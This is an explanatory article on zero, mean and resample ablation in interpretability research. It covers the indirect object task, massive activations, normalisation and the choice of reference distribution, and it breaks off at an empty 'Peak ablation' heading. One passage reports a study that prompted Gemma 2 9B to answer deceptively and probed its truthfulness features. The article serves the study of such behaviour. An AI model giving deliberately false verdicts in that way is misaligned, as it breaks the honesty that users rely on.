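# Zero, mean and resample ablation and the problem of off-distribution activations

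## What it means to knock out part of a model

Ablation is a way of finding out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher overwrites the part's output while the network runs and watches how the final answer changes. It is one of the basic tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The idea comes from brain science, where doctors since the nineteenth century have inferred what a region does from the abilities that patients lose when injury or surgery destroys it.

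Networks suit the method better than brains do in at least one respect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that a researcher can measure and manipulate every variable in a deep learning model with perfect precision. But while a surgeon can remove tissue and leave a gap, a researcher can't leave a gap in a network, because later computations need a number there. Every ablation therefore substitutes some value, and the result includes the network's response to that replacement.

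### Heads, layers and features

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel and bring in information from other positions. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. In short:

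residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + outputs of the layer's attention heads + output of its MLP

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The final residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that the heads and MLPs in every layer added to it. This picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It makes knocking out a component look as easy as deleting that component's term from the sum. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, so there are 156 terms to try deleting.

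The terms in the sum are not independent. Later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing a head in layer 3 changes what every later component receives and computes. Models also rescale the residual stream before a component reads it, so removing one large term can change the effective size of the others.

A component can be smaller than a head, such as a single neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction or learned unit in activation space that tracks a recognisable concept. An activation is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and how far it lies along a feature's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions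 from a large learned dictionary.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature should track a concept, and that turning the feature up or down should also change behaviour connected with that concept. Their example is a direction in the residual stream that can push a model towards or away from refusing requests. They add that the same model may also represent refusal in ways that nobody has found yet.

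### The Mary and John task

Many ablation experiments use the same small test, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced to study GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the next token should be "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice. A simple procedure solves every prompt of this kind by listing the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

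Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so a researcher can swap a name without changing the rest of the sentence. The answer is one token, which makes scoring easy. This convenience has kept the task in use long after GPT-2 itself stopped being an interesting model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, applies it to GPT-2 small again.

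The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses log probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same number because each name's log probability is its logit minus the same constant. A score of zero means the two names are equally likely. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. At that score, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher probability on 99.3% of the prompts.

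However, the model gave that name an average probability of only 49%. Much of the rest must have gone to words other than the two names, which the logit difference leaves out. This may also be why accuracy on the same task was only about 80% in the 2026 study, since a model can rank Mary far above John and still rank some third word first. Leaving out other words helps show how the model chooses between the two names. But a component that detects that a name should come next, and raises both names' logits equally, could be essential to completing the sentence and still have no effect on the logit difference.

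### Ablation and its effect

Suppose a model M has a component A, which produces the activation A(x) on input x. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write M_A(x, a) for running the model on x with the value of A set to a. This means computing everything before A as usual, replacing A(x) with a, and computing everything after A from the changed inputs. The model's weights stay the same.

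Such a replacement counts as an ablation when a is meant to carry no information about x. Wang and colleagues call it a knockout. Li and Janson define a strict version, total ablation, in which a must be statistically independent of the input. A fixed constant meets this condition, but A(x) plus random noise does not, because the result still depends on the original value. The usual choices for a are zero, the component's average activation, and its activation on another randomly drawn input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several more.

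The ablation effect is the resulting change in some score, averaged over a set of inputs:

ablation effect = score of M_A(x, a) − score of M(x)

The score may be the logit difference, which falls when someone ablates a helpful component. If it drops from 3.56 to 1.56 on some prompt, the effect is −2, and the odds in favour of Mary have shrunk by a factor of about seven. The score may instead be the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises, which rises when someone ablates a helpful component. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of the effect. Barez and colleagues, for example, take the intact model's score minus the altered one's.

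Loss can be measured by comparing the altered model's predictions with the correct answers or with the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson use the intact model's predictions. By that measure, no ablation can look like an improvement, since nothing matches the original model better than the original model itself. An ablation can help when predictions are compared with the correct answers. For example, Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name, and the logit difference went up when they replaced what those heads send to the output.

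An ablation effect therefore depends on the component, the replacement value, the inputs and the score, though people tend to quote it as if it depended only on the component.

### Present information and used information

An easier experiment leaves the model unchanged. A researcher records activations and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them. If the probe can predict from the residual stream which name came first in the sentence, the stream contains that information.

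A model may not use the information that a probe decodes from it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a high decoding score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Later layers may never read the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, which researchers can detect by training a second probe on random labels and checking that it does much worse. That check doesn't show whether later layers read the information. To find that out, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

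Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far decodability and causal influence can diverge. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, to judge factual statements as true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. They took a truthfulness probe that reads the model's residual stream, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the stream at layer 20 into 16,384 features. The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the probe is picking up something relevant, but most of the features it weights heavily are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to.

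Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 of them flipped 27%. Ablating features that only the probe ranked high flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" every time, so a breakdown in the model doesn't explain the flips.

The contrast is real but smaller than the 27% figure suggests. The shared features were selected partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so removing them should have some effect. When the researchers picked features on one half of the statements and ablated on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The experiment also covers only one probe on one task in one model. It still gives a modest and useful result, which is that the features a probe relies on most are a poor guide to the features the model relies on.

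Removing a piece of information without changing the output proves less than removing it and seeing a change. The information may have been unnecessary, or the model may contain a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn against reading an unchanged output as proof that the information is unused.

### Three senses of off-distribution

Changing the activation provides information that a probe can't, but it may put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Researchers call such a state off-distribution, a term they use for at least three different situations.

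An intervention may give a component a value it never takes. Some neurons can only output zero or a positive number, but a researcher can still set one to −5. The mistake is less obvious with attention heads. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to only 64 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so a replacement vector chosen freely from the whole space will usually point in directions the head cannot reach. Li and Janson avoid this by replacing the head's output at an earlier step, while it still has 64 dimensions. Steering, which means pushing an activation in a chosen direction to change behaviour, can also push it too far. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

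The component may instead receive a value it rarely takes. Suppose a neuron fires only on legal boilerplate. If it is set to its firing level on other text, the later layers receive a value that occurred in training, and they have probably learned a response to it, but that response is suited to contracts. How rare a value is depends on the reference distribution, the set of inputs that the researcher compares against. An activation that is common in computer code may never occur in sentences about Mary and John.

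The remaining case is harder to spot because each value is ordinary on its own and only the combination never occurs. In an IOI prompt, one head's output might encode that the repeated name is John. If that output is replaced with one from a prompt where the repeated name was Mary, the later layers receive "Mary is repeated" from this head and "John is repeated" from the others. The new value would still look normal in a plot of this head's activations on normal text.

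Grant and colleagues prove that such mismatches are very hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a new point r√2 from the centre. Each coordinate occurs in natural activations, but the new point is about 41% further out than any of them. Enough swaps of this kind will also produce a point outside any other shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

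Li and Janson reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The value of one neuron usually follows almost exactly from the values of the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to it produces a combination with a probability close to zero. Rejecting experiments for that reason alone would rule out almost every ablation. They instead judge an ablation by whether later computation responds to the difference.

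### A model with one component

These effects are hard to tell apart in real networks, so a toy model is useful. Its single component has an output a, which is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half. The model's final output is (a − 10)², which is 1 in both cases.

A probe on this component could always identify which half the input came from, even though the final output is 1 whatever the input. The component feeds directly into the last step, which accepts any number but in normal use receives only 9 or 11. Since this is the only component, there are no other activations for a to be inconsistent with, so any odd behaviour has to come from the value of a itself.

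## Zero ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that this is the same as deleting the component's term from the residual stream. Zero ablation is the easiest method to use because it doesn't require other inputs to average over or sample from.

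Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, show what the deletion removes by splitting an activation into two parts:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the component's average activation over many inputs, and δ(x) is the activation's deviation from that average on input x. Only δ(x) can carry information about the input, because μ is the same for every input. Replacing A(x) with μ removes only δ(x), while replacing it with zero also removes μ.

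In the toy model, where a is 9 or 11 and the output is (a − 10)², μ is 10 and δ is −1 or +1. The output is 1 in both cases, so the variation in a has no effect on it. But zero ablation sets a to 0, which raises the output to 100. Anyone who takes a large ablation effect as a sign of important information would wrongly conclude that this component's variation matters to the output.

Removing only the constant shows which part caused the jump. This leaves a at −1 or +1, and the output becomes 121 or 81. These values average 101, so losing the constant is enough to explain the whole change.

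The constant matters to this model because the last step subtracts 10 and gives normal outputs only when its input is close to 10. Zero ablation correctly shows that the model stops working without the component, but not whether the component passes on information about the model's input, which is usually what researchers want to know.

### Why zero is an arbitrary value

Suppose the component in the toy model instead outputs −1 or +1, and the last step squares that number. The component still varies in the same way, and the new model gives the same output as the old one on every input. But zeroing the component now changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1, whereas in the old model it changed the output from 1 to 100, an effect of +99.

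The same rewriting works in real transformers. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it attends to, with weights that sum to one. In GPT-2, each of those vectors includes the same fixed bias, so the average includes it too, wherever the head attends. Moving this constant out of the head and into the bias of the whole attention layer leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the effect of zeroing the head. That effect therefore depends on how much of the constant training happened to leave in the head.

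Zero is also an unusual output for a head. Its attention weights must sum to one, so it always attends to something, and it almost always writes something to the residual stream. If its natural activations cluster some distance from zero, zero ablation gives later layers a value outside that cluster. This is one of the objections raised by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. García-Carrasco and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their pruning method kept more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

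### How deleting one output rescales the others

Normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, also takes place just before the model computes the logits. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula that Llama and many other recent models use:

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

Here h is the residual stream at one position, d is its number of dimensions and ‖h‖ is its length. The result always has length √d, whatever the length of h. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, an older version that subtracts the average of the vector's entries and then rescales in the same way.

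Suppose one component contributes a vector of length 4 to the final residual stream, everything else adds up to a vector of length 3, and the two are at right angles. By Pythagoras, the stream has length 5. Zeroing the component shortens the stream to 3, and since the normalisation divides by the length, everything else now reaches the output 5/3 times as strongly.

Suppose the component doesn't directly affect the logits for Mary and John, and the rest of the model produces a logit difference of 3, which rises to 5 after the ablation. The component was making the model less confident in the correct name, but it would dampen any other prediction in the same way, and it plays no part in determining which name is correct. A researcher who sees the increase might wrongly conclude that the component specifically suppresses the correct name.

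Deleting a component whose output pointed against the rest of the stream has the opposite effect. It makes the stream longer, so the rescaling weakens everything else. The rescaling also happens before each later head and MLP, and their outputs aren't proportional to their inputs, so a change of scale in an early layer can change the content of what later layers produce.

### Massive activations

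Some numbers in a language model's residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these massive activations and defines them as larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has at most four of them among the roughly 40,000 numbers in the stream for a short sentence. They always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, while a typical value is about 0.2.

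The researchers ran the model up to layer 2, where the massive activations first appear, overwrote them once, and let the computation continue. They tried two replacements: zeros, and each activation's average over 100 sequences of text. They repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-13B at layer 4. They measured average accuracy on five question-answering tests and perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The perplexities below are for text from Wikipedia.

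| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests have two answer choices per question and the other two generally have four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. Both models did no better than this after their massive activations were set to zero.

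These activations are a real example of a large μ and an unimportant δ. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that they act as biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the text. If they had only replaced the activations with zeros, they could easily have concluded that these few numbers held a vital summary of the sentence.

The experiment also included a control, in which zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The control is weaker evidence than it sounds, because changing 0.2 to 0 barely alters the stream. Setting the largest activation to its mean provides a better comparison. In LLaMA2-7B, that activation has a standard deviation of 141, so this typically changes it hundreds of times more than the control changed an ordinary activation, and the model still worked normally.

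Normalisation probably explains much of the collapse. A vector with 4,096 entries, the width of LLaMA2-7B's residual stream, has a length of almost exactly 2,500 if one entry is 2,500 and the rest are 0.2. Normalisation then shrinks each ordinary entry to about 0.005. If the large entry is set to zero, the length drops to about 12.8 and each ordinary entry comes out at about 1, nearly 200 times its normal size. Later layers then receive a strong signal from entries that are normally close to zero.

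This also affects attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations look nearly identical to one another after normalisation, whatever the text. Many heads direct most of their attention to these tokens, a pattern called an attention sink. Attending to the sink lets a head bring in little information from other tokens. When the sink disappears, that attention goes to other tokens, and the head will probably copy in information that it normally wouldn't.

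### What later work found

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. Zeroing the massive activations was disastrous in some and almost harmless in others. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text for six of them:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
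| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The values for LLaMA-2-7B differ from those of the 2024 experiment, perhaps because Owen and colleagues included the token that marks the beginning of a text, but the conclusion for that model is the same. Mean ablation gives similar results in all six models, while the results of zero ablation range from a slight loss to total failure. The variation in these activations seems to matter little in any of the models, but the models differ enormously in how much they depend on the mean value.

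Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. Failure was more common in models whose massive activations appear suddenly in the first few layers, stay level, and vanish suddenly near the end. But Gemma-7B doesn't follow this pattern and still failed completely.

A model that collapses without its massive activations might have learned to do without them if it had been designed differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, using several designs. The standard version had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1, while a version with different normalisation had a largest activation of only 92 and a perplexity of 10.0. So the collapse in LLaMA2 reflects what that particular model learned in training, and language modelling in general doesn't require such large values.

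Some design changes do not remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested the idea that models create them because the residual stream has no protected place to store a constant. Models given a second stream that later layers could add to but not erase still developed massive activations.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reason why zeroing is so disruptive. Many neurons switch on or off at a threshold. A large constant can push a network's activations well away from these thresholds, so that small changes in the input flip few neurons. Zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, raised the number of thresholds close to each input as it passed through the network from 2,483 to 3,256, and cut the accuracy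 of next-token predictions from 41% to 21%. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four raised the count from about 12 to 43 and cut accuracy from 63% to 26%.

Zeroing the same number of random activations had very little effect on either model. But random activations are mostly small, as in the 2024 control, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing a constant from the effect of making a very large change.

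### A circuit that disappeared

Ordinary attention heads can produce the same disagreement. In May 2026, an independent researcher was halfway through drafting a report about one head that seemed to drive one feature when they tried mean ablation.

The model was Gemma 2 2B, and the researcher had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on its residual stream after layer 12. The inputs were 2,000 artificial sequences in which token B follows token A and then, after a short gap, A appears again. A model that copies patterns will predict B. One feature responded strongly to this kind of repetition. The researcher ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed. Head 3, or L12H3 for short, had by far the largest effect under zero ablation:

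| Head in layer 12 | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under mean ablation, removing the variation of head 3 didn't weaken the feature at all, and none of these heads looked like its source.

The researcher's explanation is that heads never output exactly zero during training, so the network reacts unpredictably when one does. Another possibility is that the average output of head 3 points partly along the direction the autoencoder uses to detect this feature. Removing the head would then lower the feature on every input without anything going wrong. Normalisation may also contribute. Owen and colleagues note that Gemma 2 2B normalises the outputs of its attention layers as well as their inputs, so deleting one head can rescale the others in the same layer. Which explanation is right can't be determined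 from the published numbers.

The author notes that the result covers only one layer of one model and one size of autoencoder, with artificial text. The qualitative finding held for three autoencoders trained from different random seeds, but the percentages come from a single run. The mean-ablation result also doesn't prove that head 3 is irrelevant, because several heads may each contribute a little, or other heads may take over when one loses its variation. The two methods can also agree. Ablating head 6 with either method reduced a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30%.

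### When zero is a sensible choice

For some units, zero is the normal value. Sparse autoencoder features are zero on most tokens, and so are many neurons whose output is never negative. Suppose such a neuron outputs 0 on 99% of inputs and 5 on the remaining 1%. Its mean is 0.05, a value it never takes, whereas later layers nearly always receive zero from it. Zero is therefore an ordinary value for this neuron, but setting it to zero on an input where it would have fired can still create an unusual combination with other neurons' activations.

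Training with dropout also makes zero a more reasonable replacement value. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so the network learns to work with some of them missing. However, it usually acts on individual numbers rather than whole components, so the network practically never trains with an entire head missing. If each of a head's 64 output numbers had an independent 10% chance of being set to zero, the probability of all 64 being zero at once would be 10⁻⁶⁴.

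Zero ablation is also the right choice when the goal is to find every component needed to produce a behaviour from nothing. For example, a component that signals that a name comes next may have the same output on every Mary and John prompt, in which case replacing that output with its average over those prompts changes nothing. Zero ablation can still show that the component is needed to produce "Mary", if the score is the probability of "Mary". If the question is only how the model chooses between Mary and John, it is better to leave the component's constant output in place.

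Park and colleagues, who studied how extra training for reasoning changes a model's attention heads, defend zero ablation on related grounds. They wanted to know how a model's test scores change when a group of heads is completely off. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model from 2025, they zeroed heads that became active only after this training. Accuracy fell from 26.6% to 16.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 66.2% to 59.0% on AMC, an easier one.

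They accept that mean ablation is often better for short prompts built from a template, where each position plays the same role every time. Their mathematics problems differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, so it is hard to say which activations to average. In a pilot on AMC, mean ablation of five reasoning heads lowered the score from about 60% to about 50%, and so did mean ablation of five heads from the original model's circuit. They chose zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test, and they treat a large drop as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

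That claim is reasonable, and a good average is hard to find. The pilot is less persuasive, because two groups of heads that seem equally important under mean ablation may actually be equally important. Zero ablation did separate the groups on AMC, but zeroing heads from the original model's circuit did more damage than zeroing the other group, lowering the score to 53.0%, which fits poorly with the idea of specialised reasoning heads.

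Zero ablation can also break a model in ways that have little to do with the ability being tested. When Park and colleagues zeroed heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the 1.5B model scored zero on all four benchmarks. One of these was GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which random guesses would earn some points, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. In the 7B model, the same kind of ablation raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 50.0%, and zeroing the reasoning heads raised it to 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so these gains are three and four extra correct answers.

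## Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference distribution. For N inputs x₁ to x_N from that distribution, the replacement is

μ = (A(x₁) + A(x₂) + … + A(x_N)) / N

This removes the deviation δ(x) and leaves the constant in place.

Mean ablation also avoids the rewriting problem that affects zero ablation. Moving a constant c from a component into a later bias lowers the component's mean by c and raises the bias by c, so later layers still receive the same total under mean ablation. Mean ablation therefore has the same effect on both versions of the toy model, the one whose component outputs 9 or 11 and the one whose component outputs −1 or +1.

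*Circuit Breaking* (2023) gives another argument for the mean, which is that it's the most general estimate of a value that later computations can't see. This is exactly true if squared distance measures the error. For any constant a,

average of ‖A(x) − a‖² = average of ‖A(x) − μ‖² + ‖μ − a‖²

and the last term disappears only when a = μ. But a best guess doesn't have to be a possible value. By the same measure, the best guess for the roll of a die is 3.5.

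The method also works on a single direction in activation space. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) sets the part of a vector x that lies along a direction u to its average and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x + P_u(x̄ − x)

Here x̄ is the average vector over a dataset, and P_u keeps only the part of a vector along u. Setting that part to zero is simpler but could remove a constant that the model uses as a bias.

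### Computing the average

A transformer produces an activation at every token position, so researchers must decide whether to average each position separately. Separate averages make sense for prompts from one template, where the fifth token always has the same role. The positions of names and verbs vary across the Mary and John templates, so Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. Otherwise, the mean at one position could blend a verb from one template with a preposition from another, and ablating a head would remove grammatical information as well as information about names.

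Computing a separate average for each position is unreliable when prompts differ in length. Li and Janson, who used 20,000 samples, point out that only the longest prompt may reach the last position. The mean there would then be that prompt's own activation, which identifies the prompt. When they optimise a replacement value instead of averaging, they use a single value for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

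Which positions the average covers can affect what a result means. The 2026 post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, about a head in Gemma 2 2B, appears from its code to use a single average for all positions. Every test sequence ends with a repeated token, so an average from the last position alone would have preserved the information that a token had repeated, and ablating the head couldn't have shown whether it carries that information. An average over all positions comes mostly from tokens before the repeat, which makes it a stricter test.

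A small sample makes the mean noisy. With N independent samples, the error in the mean is about 1/√N of an activation's typical deviation, or half the deviation for 4 prompts and under 1% for 20,000. With 4 prompts, the mean of a head that copies names would still contain four particular names, each at a quarter of its usual strength, and the ablation would push the model towards them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) counts sample size among the choices that can change a circuit's score.

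A bug can effectively shrink the sample too. A reader who reused the code from *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (2025) noticed that it updated its running average using the number of batches instead of the number of samples. This gives later samples too much weight. With 104 samples in batches of eight, the last eight would account for almost half of the average. The reader wasn't sure how much this affected the results.

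### What the reference distribution keeps

Averaging removes whatever varies across the reference distribution and keeps whatever is constant. If a head outputs a different name on each prompt, its mean output no longer identifies the particular name but still encodes that the output is a name.

Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts that kept the same templates but used three different random names. Each of the original Mary and John prompts repeats a name, which the model needs to solve the task, and averaging over those prompts would preserve the fact that a name is repeated. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has no single correct answer.

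For a Mary and John prompt, the possible replacements compare as follows:

| Replacement | Information it keeps | Information it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over Mary and John prompts | A name comes next, and one name appears twice | Which names appear, and which one repeats |
| Mean over prompts with three random names | A name comes next | Which names appear, and that one repeats |
| Mean over general web text | Whatever is common to most text | Everything specific to the task |
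| Zero | None | Everything, including constants |

The random-name mean still carries some information about repetition. No name repeats in those prompts, so a head that detects repeats will produce its "no repeat" output on nearly all of them, and the average will preserve it. Later layers then receive a signal that no name has repeated when one has. This still counts as ablation under Li and Janson's strict definition, because the signal doesn't depend on the current input, but it does more than remove information.

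The Gemma 9B study shows how much a reference distribution can leave out of a circuit. The researchers placed four sparse autoencoders about ten layers apart in the residual stream and searched for small sets of features that could do a task with every other feature fixed at its average for that token position. In one task, the model had to predict what Python prints when someone looks up a name in a dictionary of ages. Python prints a number if the name is there and an error message if it isn't.

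Every prompt in this task was Python code, so features that track Python were on in every example, and mean ablation left them on. One of the researchers, answering a reader's question about the method, said the team wanted circuits containing only what changes between examples, so the circuits didn't need "is python" features. With zero ablation, the circuits would have had to include every feature the task depends on.

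The remaining circuit led to a correct prediction about the whole model. It relied heavily on features that detect repeated tokens, which suggested that the model might mistake any repeated word for a dictionary key. The researchers tested this by swapping the names and ages, so that the name they looked up appeared only as a value. Python would print an error, but the unmodified model gave a probability of 66% to "1", the first digit of an age, and 8% to the start of the error message.

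Mean ablation also makes such circuits look smaller than they would under zero ablation. One of the study's circuits achieved 95% of the full model's performance with fewer than 20 features. The other features still contributed their average values, so this doesn't show that the model could do the task with those features alone.

The researchers expected to need zero ablation for tasks without a template, because no position has a consistent role to average over. A single average over all positions would still be possible. A reader asked how well that would work, but the researchers' reply didn't address the question.

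### The ablation and the task

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. If the activations outside the circuit are set to their mean over prompts with random names, they already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to compute which name, whereas under zero ablation it also has to compute that the next word is a name.

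In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that every clearly stated question has a correct ablation. Zero ablation suits asking how a model produces a behaviour from scratch, while mean ablation approximates how a model typically behaves over some distribution. One of the paper's authors agreed and said this was what they meant by "the ablation determines the task".

Another comment argued that a mean over general web text should work just as well as zero for finding the from-scratch circuit, because it wouldn't contain the information that a name comes next. The term "mean ablation" is therefore incomplete without the distribution used to compute the mean. The author accepted this too.

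The commenter is right that both replacements can address the same question, but their effects on a model can differ greatly, as they did with LLaMA2-7B's massive activations. A web-text mean removes task-specific information and keeps the constants that the model needs for any text, so it will often be the better choice for the from-scratch question.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that if a component's average activation on general text is close to zero, replacing its activation with random draws from general text is like zero ablation with added noise. Mean ablation, using the average instead of random draws, would be like zero ablation without the noise.

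### A balanced average on a single prompt

Ahmad and colleagues also worked out how the mix of inputs in the reference distribution affects the result. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical. In each model, they found one or two neurons that account for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, they describe any replacement value v by its dose:

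dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its original activation and the partner's, and −1 sets it to the partner's. If a fraction q of the reference distribution has the same truth value as the current statement, mean ablation gives an average dose of 2q − 1. This is zero when the distribution is half true and half false. If 75% of it is true, the average dose is 0.5 on true statements, which weakens the signal, and −0.5 on false ones, which reverses it.

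Even with a balanced distribution, the dose is zero only on average. Suppose the mean is 10, and a true statement and its false partner give activations of 11.5 and 10.5. Replacing 11.5 with 10 gives a dose of −2, which moves the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. In the experiment, doses reached a size of 5.1. The largest occur when the two statements in a pair produce similar activations, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

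### Averages that never occur

In the toy model, mean ablation sets the component to 10, a value it never outputs, and the final output falls from 1 to (10 − 10)² = 0. The error is much smaller than with zero ablation, but the result still wrongly suggests that the component's variation matters to the output.

An unbalanced reference distribution would give yet another result. If the component outputs 11 on a fraction p of the reference inputs, the mean is 9 + 2p and the output after ablation is (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 when p = 0.9.

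The problem comes from averaging activations before running the rest of the model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation does this, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of different replacements. The two methods agree if everything after the component is linear, but the toy model has a squaring step. Its outputs at 9 and 11 average 1, while its output at 10, the mean input, is 0.

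*Causal scrubbing* (2022), from Redwood Research, describes how mean ablation could make an irrelevant component look useful or harmful in a model that predicts numbers. Suppose the model happens to give higher answers when the component is at its mean, which training never corrected because that state never came up. Mean ablation then increases the error on data where the model's predictions are already too high, so the component looks useful, and reduces the error where they are too low, so the component looks harmful.

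Averages of vectors also tend to be too short. Setting a to zero in the squared-distance formula gives

average of ‖A(x)‖² = ‖μ‖² + average of ‖δ(x)‖²

so the mean is shorter than a typical activation unless the activation never varies. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 3 that is the same for every name and, at right angles to it, a vector of length 4 that depends on the name. Its output always has length 5. If the name-specific parts cancel out over many names, the mean has length 3, which no name produces. Normalisation will then also rescale everything else in the residual stream.

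In some networks, replacing a unit's activation with its mean harms performance more than replacing it with zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports this for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled pictures. Units in these networks often output exactly zero, so zero is probably a more typical activation than the mean.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared mean and zero ablation on reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. Mean ablation gave more variable results, so the researchers used zero ablation for the rest of their experiments.

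These problems don't always change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that mean activations over a corpus can be off-distribution, and its main experiments instead use activations from an alternative version of each input. When the researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with mean ablation, removing the neurons for one ability still harmed that ability more than others.

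### Peak ablation

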